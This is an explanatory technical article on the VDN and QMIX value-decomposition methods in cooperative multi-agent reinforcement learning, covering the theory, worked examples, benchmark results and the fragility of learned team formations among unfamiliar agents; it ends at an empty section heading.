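# VDN and QMIX: how value decomposition works, and why a learned team formation can fail among unfamiliar agents

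## What are VDN and QMIX, and what is a learned team formation?

Value decomposition networks (VDN) and QMIX are two methods for training a team of artificial agents that share a single reward. Both belong to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error alongside one another. Researchers at DeepMind introduced VDN in 2017, and a group based mainly at the University of Oxford introduced QMIX in 2018. In both methods, each agent has a neural network that scores its available actions, and training combines these scores into one estimate of how well the team will do. VDN adds the scores, while QMIX passes them through a second network, the mixing network, built so that the team's estimate never falls when one agent's score rises. After training, each agent takes the action its own network scores highest.

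Agents trained this way can develop a division of labour that nobody programmed, such as one agent chasing while others cut off the escape. It works because the whole team learned it together, against particular opponents. It may not work if a teammate breaks down, a newcomer takes its place or the opponents play differently.

### The setting

In Tag, a chase game from a standard collection of simple simulated worlds called the multi-particle environment, three large, slow predators must touch one smaller, faster prey. *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) uses a version in which each predator perceives its own position and velocity and those of the prey and the nearest other predator, but not those of the third predator. When a predator touches the prey, the whole team receives the reward.

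The usual formal model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, n agents act in a world with state s, which in Tag would cover the positions and velocities of all four bodies. Agent i doesn't see s. It receives only an observation, and it picks an action a_i based on its history τ_i of observations and actions. All agents act simultaneously, and their actions form the joint action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action, and the team receives a single number as its reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

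An agent's policy is its rule for turning histories into actions. Solving the problem means finding the n policies that together bring the team the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The memory in τ_i matters because policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, as Amato (2026) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

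Memory also greatly increases the number of policies to search. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, receives one of two possible observations at each step, and acts four times. It can then face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different observation histories, and a policy must choose an action for each, which gives 2^15 = 32,768 policies. Two such agents have about a billion joint policies, even though this problem is far smaller than the games researchers want to solve. In the worst case, the computation needed to solve a Dec-POMDP exactly grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, so in practice researchers use learning methods that find approximate solutions.

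### One learner, or many

The learning method beneath both VDN and QMIX is Q-learning. For a single agent that sees the full state, Q(s, a) is an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. The agent acts, receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′ and corrects the old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

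The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, which is a newer estimate that includes the reward just received, minus the old estimate. With an old estimate of 2, a reward of 1, a best next value of 3, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the newer estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The error is 1.7, so Q(s, a) moves from 2 to 2.17.

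Real problems have too many states to store these values in a table. Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network and train it to minimize the squared error on stored past experience. An older copy of the network, updated periodically, provides the value of the next state, because learning becomes unstable if the target changes with every update. When the agent cannot see the full state, a recurrent network summarizes the history τ, and Q(τ, a) replaces Q(s, a).

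The simplest way to extend this to a team is to treat the team as one agent, with a central learner that reads every observation and chooses the joint action. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 10^5 = 100,000 joint actions, and ten such agents have ten billion. A central controller also needs to communicate with every agent at every step, which many applications do not allow.

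*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), which introduced VDN, reports that centralised learners failed even on fairly simple two-player tasks. It calls one pattern of failure the "lazy agent" problem. One agent learns something useful first. When the second agent explores, it interferes with the first and lowers the team's reward, so the learner settles on a policy in which the second agent does little. The paper's example is a two-player football team rewarded for goals. If one player has become the better scorer, the weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, and the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

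The opposite extreme is independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns by itself and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This keeps each agent's problem small, but Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same situation leads to the same spread of outcomes, which isn't true when the teammates are learning too. An agent may also receive reward for something a teammate did out of its sight and credit its own action instead. Sunehag and colleagues cite an older result by Claus and Boutilier, in which independent learners failed on a game with two agents, three actions each and no changing state because they could not distinguish a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment.

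Independent learning is not guaranteed to converge, even with unlimited exploration. But *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) calls it a surprisingly strong benchmark in practice, and it beats VDN in Tag.

### Training together, acting alone

VDN and QMIX take a middle course called centralised training with decentralised execution. Training often happens in a simulator, where the true state and every agent's observations are available. Rashid and colleagues let the learning algorithm use the full state and all the agents' histories, but agent i's learned policy may depend only on its own history, τ_i.

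Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s, in which a planner worked out a solution for the team and then gave each member its part. To his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the approach. He includes in it any information or coordination that agents can use while learning but not while acting, including their teammates' policies.

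VDN and QMIX are value decomposition methods. Training fits the joint action value, Q_tot, to the reward. Q_tot estimates the team's discounted future reward if the agents take a given combination of actions now. Each method computes Q_tot from one score per agent, Q_i, which depends only on that agent's history and action. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer paper on QMIX, explains that Q_i is strictly a utility, because it does not estimate an expected return on its own. Q_i ranks the agent's actions, and its numerical values are meaningful only as inputs to Q_tot.

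### Two blockers and a pursuer

Varela and colleagues trained VDN predators in Tag against a prey with fixed behaviour, which it had learned beforehand with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. In the best VDN team, two predators became blockers that wandered at random, which was enough to restrain the prey's movement. The third became a pursuer that chased the prey and relied on the blockers to corner it.

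The rules of Tag don't assign these roles. They are an example of a learned team formation, which is the arrangement of positions, roles and timing that agents trained together settle into. (Elsewhere in the field, "team formation" usually means choosing which agents to group together, as in *Learning Bilateral Team Formation in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moslemi and Lee, 2025).) A learned formation need not be a fixed shape. The blockers here held no particular line, and they were blockers because of how their movement affected the prey and how the pursuer used that effect.

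Varela and colleagues ran the same experiment mainly to test DVDN, a distributed version of VDN in which the predators have no central trainer and instead pass their temporal-difference errors to their neighbours. Although DVDN imitates VDN's updates, its best team behaved very differently. Two predators ran away from the prey and out of the normal bounds of the arena. The prey then stopped moving, and the third predator bumped into it repeatedly. At its best point in training, DVDN averaged a return of 31.41 over ten runs, against 18.33 for VDN and 23.00 for independent learners.

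Varela and colleagues blame the prey's training. Its policy was fixed, and predators that leave the arena put it in unfamiliar situations where it had no sensible response. They compare this to earlier work by Gleave and colleagues on adversarial policies, which beat a trained opponent by confusing it rather than by playing especially well. They think the two closely related algorithms ended up so far apart because random exploration led the teams to learn different behavior, and that DVDN's rougher estimate of the team's error may have added variety.

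The learner that failed here was the prey, a single agent, not the VDN team. No one tested the VDN predators against a new prey or replaced one of the blockers with a DVDN runner. The description of the roles is also qualitative and covers only each method's best policy, so it does not establish how often VDN predators end up as two blockers and a pursuer. Still, the case shows that a trained agent can be competent against the behaviour it learned with but helpless against unfamiliar behaviour, and that one game can have more than one workable way to coordinate. When a team happens to settle on one of several such ways, the choice is a convention, and a skilled partner used to another convention may be of no use. For example, a pursuer trained with blockers would presumably get little help from two runners outside the arena, unless the prey happened to freeze.

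### Four ways to upset a formation

For a trained agent, everything else in the game is part of the environment, including the physics, the opponents and its teammates. During training, the teammates' changing behaviour makes independent learning unstable. A change after training is in one way worse, because the agent has normally stopped learning and can respond only with the policy it already has. Teammates or opponents are outside the training distribution when their behaviour, abilities or number differ from what the agent met in training. A team can encounter them in four main ways.

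A known teammate may change. For example, one of the blockers may break down, or an attacker may take control of it and make it choose bad actions. The other two predators still have the policies they learned with it, so they may keep relying on a blocker that no longer blocks.

A stranger may also join the team, such as an agent from another run of the same algorithm, an agent trained with a different algorithm, or a human player. The stranger may be as good at the game as the agent it replaces, but the difficulty is that it learned a different convention.

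The team's old division of labour could become pointless if the opponents change while the team stays the same, for example if the prey never runs or has learned to slip between the blockers. VDN and QMIX assign no utility to the opponents. In VDN, the opponents' behaviour affects training only through the agents' observations and rewards. QMIX also uses the full state s, which can include the opponents, during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own history.

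Finally, the number of agents or their abilities may change. For example, a fourth predator may arrive, or one of the three may become slower. The software may be unable to handle the extra predator, because a network built to take in readings for a fixed number of agents has no obvious place for another. Even if the network can handle a fourth predator, a split into two blockers and one pursuer has no ready-made role for it.

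These cases overlap in practice. A broken agent is in effect one with fewer abilities, and a team that loses a member has also changed in size. The distinction still matters because training for one kind of change may not help with another. For instance, an agent that trains with teammates that fail at random gets no experience with competent partners that have different habits.

Predator-prey games like Tag are often used to study such changes. They are small enough that a researcher can watch a team and name the roles, but their scores can be hard to interpret. As the frozen prey showed, a higher return may come from better coordination or from a gap in the opponent's training. The other main test bed is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each allied unit is a separate agent with its own limited view, and the team must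 defeat all the enemy units. Some battles use one type of unit, and others mix types. Rashid and colleagues trained QMIX on both kinds, including a battle with five identical marines and one with two Stalkers and three Zealots.

Researchers report SMAC results as win rates, the share of battles that the team wins. This makes methods easy to compare, but researchers cannot tell from a lower win rate after a disruption whether the units lost their positions, their timing or simply too much firepower. No published experiment appears to disturb the spatial formation of a VDN or QMIX team while holding everything else fixed. The available evidence is about roles, conventions and tactics, and it is relevant to formations only to the extent that these are.

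## How does VDN divide a team's value among its agents?

VDN treats the team's value as a sum with one term per agent:

Q_tot(τ, a) = Q_1(τ_1, a_1) + Q_2(τ_2, a_2) + … + Q_n(τ_n, a_n)

Here τ is all the agents' histories together and a is their joint action. The environment supplies only the team reward, so there is no correct value to train any single utility against. Training instead adjusts the utilities until their sum predicts the team's future reward well.

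Sunehag and colleagues justify the sum with a special case in which the reward is itself a sum of two parts, one depending on what agent 1 observes and does, the other on what agent 2 observes and does. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so the team's value splits exactly into two parts. But each part depends on the full state and both agents' actions, since one agent can get in the other's way. VDN approximates each part with a function of a single agent's history. The approximation works best when an agent's share of the future reward depends mostly on its own observations and actions.

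### From observations to a sum

In the 2017 experiments, each agent received as input a window of 5 × 5 squares in three colour channels, or 75 numbers. A layer of 32 units processed these and fed a recurrent network, also with 32 units. A final layer estimated how good the agent's situation was overall and how much each action would add or subtract, then combined the two into one utility per action.

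During training, an agent usually takes the action with the highest utility but sometimes takes a random one, so that it keeps exploring. Amato sets out a simple version of the whole procedure:

1. The agents play an episode, and the algorithm stores their observations, their actions and the team's rewards.
2. The algorithm draws a stored episode and runs each agent's recurrent network through it from the first step, so that the summary of the history is right at every point.
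3. At each step, it adds up the utilities of the actions the agents actually took. This gives Q_tot.
4. It computes a target from the reward and the best utilities at the next step, which come from older copies of the networks: y = r + γ [ max Q_1(τ_1′, a_1′) + … + max Q_n(τ_n′, a_n′) ].
5. It adjusts the weights of all the networks to reduce the squared error, (y − Q_tot)².

The last step uses backpropagation to carry the error back through the sum into each agent's network and adjust it. After training, the sum is no longer needed, and each agent keeps only its own network.

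### Why the agents can choose separately

The target should contain the value of the best joint action at the next step, but the procedure never searches the joint actions. It lets each agent find its own best action and adds the results. This is valid because VDN satisfies a condition called Individual-Global-Max, or IGM, which Son and colleagues formulated in 2019. The utilities satisfy IGM for Q_tot at a given set of histories if

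argmax Q_tot(τ, a) = ( argmax Q_1(τ_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(τ_n, a_n) )

where argmax means the action, or joint action, with the highest value. In words, if each agent takes its own best action, the team takes the best joint action according to Q_tot.

Because Q_tot is a sum, the agents maximize it when each maximizes its own utility. Let a_i* be an action that maximizes agent i's utility, and let a* be the joint action made of these choices. For any joint action a, Q_i(τ_i, a_i) is at most Q_i(τ_i, a_i*) for every agent. Adding these n inequalities shows that Q_tot for a is at most Q_tot for a*. If any agent switches from a_i* to an action with a lower utility, its term falls while the others stay the same, so the sum falls. The maximum of the sum therefore equals the sum of the maxima, an identity that *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*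 (2025) also derives for VDN.

The saving is large. For five agents with ten actions each, VDN compares 5 × 10 = 50 utilities instead of 100,000 joint actions.

IGM concerns only the estimate Q_tot, not the reward the team will actually get. If the sum fits the real values badly, the agents may choose a joint action that is best by Q_tot but poor in practice. This can happen in games where an action helps only if a teammate matches it. But Amato points out that a poor approximation may still lead the agents to the right actions, because their choices depend only on how the actions rank.

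### One update, and where credit comes from

Suppose two agents take actions with utilities 3 and 1, so Q_tot is 4. The team receives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the agents' best utilities at the next step are 3 and 2. The target is 1 + 0.9 × (3 + 2) = 5.5, and the error is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5.

Both agents receive this error of 1.5. Changing either utility changes the sum by the same amount, so the squared error has the same gradient with respect to each utility. If the utilities were stored in a table and the step size were 0.1, they would rise to 3.15 and 1.15. In a neural network, the same error changes each agent's weights differently, because the weights affect each output differently. Two independent learners would compute separate errors: 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 3 = 0.7 for the first, and 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 1.8 for the second.

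A single update therefore doesn't show which agent earned the reward. VDN can learn this only when the agents try many combinations of actions. For example, in a one-step game, two agents can each work or idle. The team receives 2 if agent 1 works and 0 if agent 1 idles, whatever agent 2 does. All utilities start at 0, and the step size is again 0.1.

| Joint action (agent 1, agent 2) | Reward | Q_tot before | Error | Agent 1: work / idle | Agent 2: work / idle |
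|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work, idle | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 / 0 | 0 / 0.20 |
| idle, idle | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 / −0.02 | 0 / 0.18 |
| work, work | 2 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.38 / −0.02 | 0.18 / 0.18 |

The first update raises agent 2's utility for idling, although agent 1 did the work. After the third update, agent 2's two actions have equal utilities, while agent 1 clearly prefers to work. If the agents keep trying all four joint actions, agent 1's utilities settle at 1.5 for working and −0.5 for idling, and agent 2's settle at 0.5 for both actions.

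Agent 2 contributes nothing, yet its utilities end up at 0.5. This is harmless because each agent chooses by comparing the utilities of its own actions, so adding a constant to all of one agent's utilities and subtracting it from all of the other's changes neither agent's choice nor the sum. But if agent 2 had always worked when agent 1 worked and idled when agent 1 idled, VDN could not have separated their contributions, however much data it had. The utilities also depend on the teammates an agent trained with, because they average over what those teammates did.

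Some of VDN's inventors later wrote, in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023), that the credit an agent receives depends on how well its state and action predict the team's return. An agent can therefore receive credit for a return it did not cause.

### Rewards an agent did not earn

VDN's additive form was a response to the problem of spurious rewards, in which independent learners misplace credit. Suppose a teammate delivers an object and the team receives 5 points. An independent learner that did not predict the reward has an unexplained gain of 5, so it raises the value of whatever it was doing. In VDN, the teammate's utility can rise before the delivery. Q_tot then already includes the 5 points, so the joint error is close to zero and the other agent's utility hardly changes. This protection takes time to develop because, early in training, neither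 agent's utility reflects the coming delivery, and the same error raises both.

Sunehag and colleagues plotted both agents' utilities for a trained team in Fetch, a game of this kind. Each agent's utility generally rose ahead of its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the environment had rewarded only the team as a whole. The plot covers one team in one game, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how reliably it works.

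Summing the agents' values does not directly fix the lazy agent problem. Sunehag and colleagues found that basic VDN could still produce a lazy agent, and that having the agents share a network helped.

### The original experiments

The 2017 paper tested VDN on two-player games in small mazes. An agent could see four squares ahead and two to either side, so it often couldn't see its teammate.

In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends of the map and each must reach a goal at the other end. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out. In Fetch, both agents cross the map to collect objects and bring them back, earning 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each return. The best plan is to alternate, so that one agent arrives at the pick-up point as the other gets home. Each of these games has an open map, a map with one corridor and a map with two. The seventh task, Checkers, has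 apples behind a wall of lemons. One agent earns the team 10 points per apple and loses 10 per lemon, while the other earns or loses only 1. The second agent should eat the lemons in the way and leave the apples to the first.

Sunehag and colleagues compared VDN with independent learners and with two centralised agents. One centralised agent chose directly among all joint actions, and the other read both observations but still split its value into a sum. They also added three features to VDN in various combinations:

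- Weight sharing gives both agents the same network.
- Role information adds a label to each observation that identifies the agent.
- Information channels feed part of one agent's network into the other's, either before or after the recurrent layer. Agents with these channels no longer act on their own observations alone.

Each design was trained on each task in ten runs of 50,000 episodes. All the VDN variants did much better overall than the independent learners and the agent that chose among joint actions. The centralised agent with a sum performed between these two groups, which suggests that the sum helps even without separate observations, and that separate observations help further.

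The added features helped in some games and hurt in others. On the one-corridor map in Fetch, VDN without weight sharing produced a lazy agent, while VDN with weight sharing and role information learned the task perfectly. In Switch, adding role information improved on weight sharing alone, because two agents that must pass each other in a corridor do better if they aren't identical. Weight sharing caused trouble in Checkers, where one network had to produce values ten times larger for one agent than for the other. Information channels generally made learning harder but helped in Checkers, and agents learned faster with the channel before the recurrent layer than after it.

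This was good evidence that a learned sum beats the two obvious alternatives on small problems, but limited evidence about teams in general. The paper tested only two-player teams in games its authors had designed, and every agent played with the partner it had trained with. It left larger teams to future work.

### What sharing a network does

Weight sharing, more commonly called parameter sharing, means that all the agents use the same network weights. The network learns from every agent's experience, so a skill that one agent discovers is immediately available to the others. Sharing also reduces the number of weights to train.

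Sunehag and colleagues describe the effect of parameter sharing as agent invariance: if two agents swapped histories, they would swap actions too. An agent therefore cannot be lazy in a situation where its teammate would be active. Adding role information loosens this, since the network can then respond differently to the same history depending on the agent's label. Three predators sharing one network can still divide the work between two blockers and a pursuer, because they see different things or carry different labels.

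How much sharing helps depends on the task. Varela and colleagues compared VDN with and without it on level-based foraging, where agents search a grid world for food to collect and rarely receive rewards. Sharing raised VDN's best average return from 0.85 to 0.94 on the easy version and from 0.44 to 0.56 on the hard one. In a game where two agents guard a landmark against an adversary, it made no clear difference (8.82 without sharing, 8.73 with it). Published results for VDN can therefore reflect this choice as well as the method of summing the agents' values. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, released widely used software that lets researchers switch sharing on or off.

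### VDN as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Amato says that researchers often use VDN as a baseline but that its simple sum can perform poorly compared with more sophisticated methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls the additive assumption restrictive. But recent papers still include VDN, and it is not always the weakest method.

Some papers build on VDN. *QSIM* (2026) proposes a correction for overestimated values, adds it to VDN, QMIX and a later method called QPLEX, and reports results that match or beat the originals. Other papers use VDN for comparison. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of VDN in a survival game alongside three policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agents' policies directly. One of the policy-gradient methods did best, but it reached only 18%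 of the maximum reward on the hardest setting after three billion steps. The game rewards agents individually by default, so it differs somewhat from the problem VDN was designed for, in which agents share a team reward.

Newer methods do not reliably beat older ones outside the games they became known for. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many algorithms regarded as state of the art on SMAC and a football simulator may do worse than standard baselines on other fully cooperative tasks. In *PairVDN* (2025), QMIX became unstable on the Box Jump task when the team grew from 8 agents to 16. VDN did about as well as the paper's own method, which scores agents in pairs, for the first 400 steps and then fell behind. These experiments used simple networks without memory, which may have affected the methods differently.

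The most detailed recent comparison comes from Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*. They used a grid world where agents must get past lasers to reach exits. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that a teammate can pass behind it. They used a logic solver to sort random layouts into those a team can complete without this help and those that require it. They then trained five algorithms for a million steps and tested them on unseen layouts.

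On small layouts that required no help, both agents got out in 75.7% of episodes with VDN, 55.1% with QMIX, and 78.8% with MAPPO, a policy-gradient method. On small layouts that required help, no algorithm got both agents out in more than 0.4% of episodes. In a second experiment, with three agents and five different patterns of required help, VDN had the highest share of agents reaching an exit in every pattern, averaging 16.1%, and QMIX the lowest, averaging 6.9%. But VDN got all three agents out in only 0.005% of episodes, so its lead came almost entirely from agents that left teammates behind. Molinghen and colleagues had tuned every algorithm to maximize individual exits because complete successes were too rare to tune for.

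## What does QMIX add, and what can it still not represent?

VDN counts every agent's utility equally in every situation, and it ignores the full state s even though a simulator can supply it during training. QMIX keeps one utility per agent but combines the utilities with a learned function that depends on the state:

Q_tot(τ, a, s) = f_s( Q_1(τ_1, a_1), …, Q_n(τ_n, a_n) )

QMIX can learn many forms of f_s, as long as Q_tot never falls when an agent's utility rises. This condition, called monotonicity, is written ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i. VDN's sum satisfies it because each derivative is 1, so QMIX can represent everything VDN can and more.

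### From utilities to Q_tot

The agent networks work as they do in VDN. For StarCraft, Rashid and colleagues used a recurrent network with 64 units. It took the agent's latest observation and previous action and output a utility for each available action. The agents shared parameters and had labels to tell them apart.

The mixing network takes the utilities of the actions the agents chose and outputs Q_tot. It had one hidden layer of 32 units:

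Q_tot = w_2 · g(W_1 q + b_1) + b_2

Here q is the list of utilities, W_1 and w_2 are weights, and b_1 and b_2 are biases. The function g leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones to between −1 and 0, keeping their order.

In QMIX, the mixing network's weights and biases are produced by hypernetworks, which are networks whose outputs serve as the weights of another network. The hypernetworks take the full state s as input, so the mixing network changes from one state to the next, whereas an ordinary network's weights are learned directly and are the same for every input. QMIX takes the absolute value of each mixing weight, so none is negative. The biases can have either sign because they don't multiply any utility.

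QMIX trains the same way as VDN, except that the mixing network replaces the sum in both the estimate and the target. Backpropagation through the mixing network multiplies the error for agent i by ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, so the agents no longer all receive the same error. If Q_tot currently responds four times as strongly to one agent's utility as to another's, the first agent's utility receives four times the correction. After training, the mixing network and the hypernetworks are no longer needed.

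### Why the agents can still choose separately

Start from any joint action a and switch the agents one at a time from a_i to a_i*, the action with the highest utility. Each switch raises that agent's utility or leaves it unchanged, so by monotonicity it cannot lower Q_tot. After n switches the team has reached a*, and Q_tot for a* is at least as high as it was for a. Since a could be any joint action, a* is a best joint action by Q_tot, as IGM requires. (If a mixing weight is exactly zero, other joint actions may tie with a*, but none can beat it.)

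A mixing network with a single hidden unit shows the same thing in numbers. Suppose that in some state the hypernetworks produce

Q_tot = 2 · g(2Q_1 + 0.5Q_2 − 3) + 1

Agent 1 has a utility of 1 for retreating and 2 for advancing. Agent 2 has a utility of 0 for holding fire and 4 for shooting.

| Joint action | 2Q_1 + 0.5Q_2 − 3 | After g | Q_tot |
|---|---|---|---|
| retreat, hold | −1 | −0.63 | −0.26 |
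| advance, hold | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| retreat, shoot | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| advance, shoot | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Advancing is better than retreating whatever agent 2 does, which matches agent 1's own ranking. But the gain from advancing is 3.26 if agent 2 holds fire and 4 if agent 2 shoots. In VDN, the two gains would have to be equal.

If the weight on Q_1 were −2 instead of 2, advancing would lower Q_tot. Agent 1 would still advance, because it chooses using only its own utilities, so the team's joint action would no longer maximize Q_tot. QMIX prevents this by taking the absolute value of the weights its hypernetworks produce, so no weight can be negative.

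### Why the state enters through the hypernetworks

QMIX feeds the state to hypernetworks, which set the mixing network's weights and biases. Feeding the state directly into the mixing network alongside the utilities would be simpler, but Q_tot could then never fall when a number in the state rose, because the mixing network's weights can't be negative. In StarCraft the state includes the enemies' health, and a healthier enemy is usually bad for the team. Rashid and colleagues point out that only the utilities need to affect Q_tot monotonically. The hypernetworks can lower a weight or a bias when the enemy is healthy and raise it when a particular unit's choice matters more.

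Giving the mixing network the state cannot make up for everything an agent fails to see. Suppose two situations look identical to an agent but require different actions. The agent's utilities are the same in both, so it ranks its actions the same way, and the mixing network cannot reverse that ranking in one of them. Rashid and colleagues therefore limit their claim that QMIX can represent every monotonic combination of utilities to agents that observe the full state.

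### The two-step game

Rashid and colleagues designed a small game to show the benefit of QMIX's extra flexibility. In the first step, agent 1 chooses A or B, and agent 2's action has no effect. If agent 1 chose A, the team receives 7 in the second step whatever the agents do. If it chose B, the reward depends on both agents' second actions: 0 if both play A, 1 if only one plays B, and 8 if both play B. The best plan is for agent 1 to choose B in the first step and for both agents to play B in the second.

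They trained each method for 5,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.99. The agents acted entirely at random, which ensured that they tried every joint action, so a failure could not be due to poor exploration.

| Choice | True value | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step: agent 1 plays A | 6.93 | 6.94 | 6.93 |
| First step: agent 1 plays B | 7.92 | 6.35 | 7.92 |
| After B: both play A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
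| After B: agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| After B: agent 1 plays B, agent 2 plays A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| After B: both play B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

In the second step, an agent that plays B adds 1 to the reward if its teammate plays A and 7 if its teammate plays B. In a sum, each agent's gain from playing B has to be the same in both cases, and the best fit is 4. The sums that best fit the four rewards are −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, which is roughly what VDN learned.

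VDN still ranks the second-step actions correctly, so the team would earn 8 if agent 1 played B. But VDN estimates the best outcome after B at about 6.5, which is less than the 7 available after A, so agent 1 plays A and the team earns 7. QMIX represents all the rewards exactly and chooses B.

A version of QMIX whose mixing weights ignored the state also earned 8, so the state-dependent weights were not responsible for the difference. A version that used the state but had no hidden layer earned 7.

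### StarCraft in 2018

Rashid and colleagues then compared QMIX, VDN and independent learners in six StarCraft II battles between identical armies. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy at medium difficulty. The team's reward was the damage it dealt, plus bonuses for each kill and for winning. As a reference, they wrote a simple rule that used information from the whole map and made each unit attack the nearest enemy until that enemy died.

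Independent learners never learned to win consistently. VDN did better everywhere because it learned to focus fire, with several units shooting the same enemy to kill it sooner. This was enough to win most battles with five or eight marines per side. With eight marines, VDN matched QMIX, but the simple rule also won 95% of those battles. VDN could not win consistently with three marines, where a team needs finer control. QMIX was strongest overall, and its lead was largest in two battles with mixed armies, one with three Stalkers and five Zealots and the other with a Colossus added. VDN won these two battles less often than even the simple rule, which won 45% and 70% respectively.

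The teams also arranged themselves differently, though not in every battle. With eight marines, both methods learned to form a semicircle and shoot the approaching enemies from the sides. With two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range, VDN's units ran left and attacked whatever came into range. QMIX's Zealots first blocked the enemy Zealots while the Stalkers fired from safety, then moved on to the enemy Stalkers. Rashid and colleagues described these learned team formations only qualitatively. They did not report how often each one appeared or what happened if one of its members failed.

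The researchers removed parts of QMIX to find out why it did better. With three marines, a mixing network without a hidden layer could do just as well. In the mixed battles, QMIX needed both the state and the hidden layer. Without the state, it was about as good as VDN or slightly better. VDN with an added term that depended on the state did not learn to protect the Stalkers.

Part of QMIX's lead over VDN in early comparisons came from how researchers had set up the software. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, retested QMIX, VDN and several later methods after searching for good settings for each, including the optimizer, the length of the exploration period and the number of future rewards used in each target. QMIX averaged 94.9% and VDN 91.2% across nine of the harder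 SMAC battles and a predator-prey game. QMIX won one difficult battle 75% of the time, against 43% for VDN, but VDN won another 87% of the time, against 84% for QMIX. Both methods had scored 0% in some of these battles in earlier tests.

### An agent's ranking cannot depend on a simultaneous choice

Monotonicity also limits what QMIX can represent. If agent 1's utility is higher for x than for y, then Q_tot is at least as high for x as for y, whatever agent 2 does at that moment. QMIX therefore cannot exactly represent a game in which agent 1 should choose x if agent 2 chooses x, and y if agent 2 chooses y.

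A monotonic function can represent some games that require a partner. Suppose two predators must grab the prey together, and a lone grab earns no reward but carries no penalty. Grabbing is then never worse than waiting, so a monotonic function can represent the rewards. If a lone grab is penalized, however, grabbing is the best action when the teammate grabs and the worst when it doesn't, which a monotonic function can't represent.

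Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, used a game with this structure to expose the limits of VDN and QMIX. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, and the team receives:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play A, which earns 8. *QPLEX* (2020), which introduced the method of that name, reports that QMIX valued this joint action at −8.0 and VDN at −6.2. QMIX's −8 is the average of the five rewards that involve A. The agents learn to avoid A, and the team gets 0.

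*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) argues that the failure comes from minimizing the total squared error, because raising the estimate for the best joint action would add too much error to the estimates for the others. It gives QMIX's best fit as a table with −12 in the top left corner and correct values everywhere else.

The arithmetic doesn't support their argument for these rewards. Their table has a squared error of 20² = 400. A table with 8 in the corner and −6 everywhere else is also monotonic, has a squared error of only 8 × 6² = 288, and leads both agents to play A. The best fit therefore gives the right answer if all nine joint actions count equally. Their argument does work if the penalty is slightly larger, such as −14 instead of −12. The best fit that ranks A last for both agents then has an error of 387, against 392 for the best fit that ranks it first.

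So in the original game QMIX could represent a better fit than the one it learned, probably because training improves the fit in small steps and can get stuck when every small change makes the fit worse. The data also shift as the agents learn. Once both agents avoid A, they rarely play it together, so the reward of 8 has little influence on the average.

This limit applies only to what teammates do at the same moment. An agent can still react to anything it has already observed. For example, a Zealot can hold its position after seeing a Stalker fall back, because the retreat is now part of the Zealot's history and can change its utilities. QMIX could learn to shield the Stalkers this way, because the manoeuvre unfolds over many steps.

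The limit is on the values QMIX can represent, not on the policies agents can follow. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is the best choice under some monotonic Q_tot. For example, suppose two agents receive 1 if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise. QMIX can't represent these rewards exactly, but it has two equally good approximations, each of which values one matching pair at 1 and the other three pairs at 1/3. Under either one, the agents match and receive the full reward. Whether the limit makes a team more fragile among unfamiliar agents is a separate question.

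### Relative overgeneralisation

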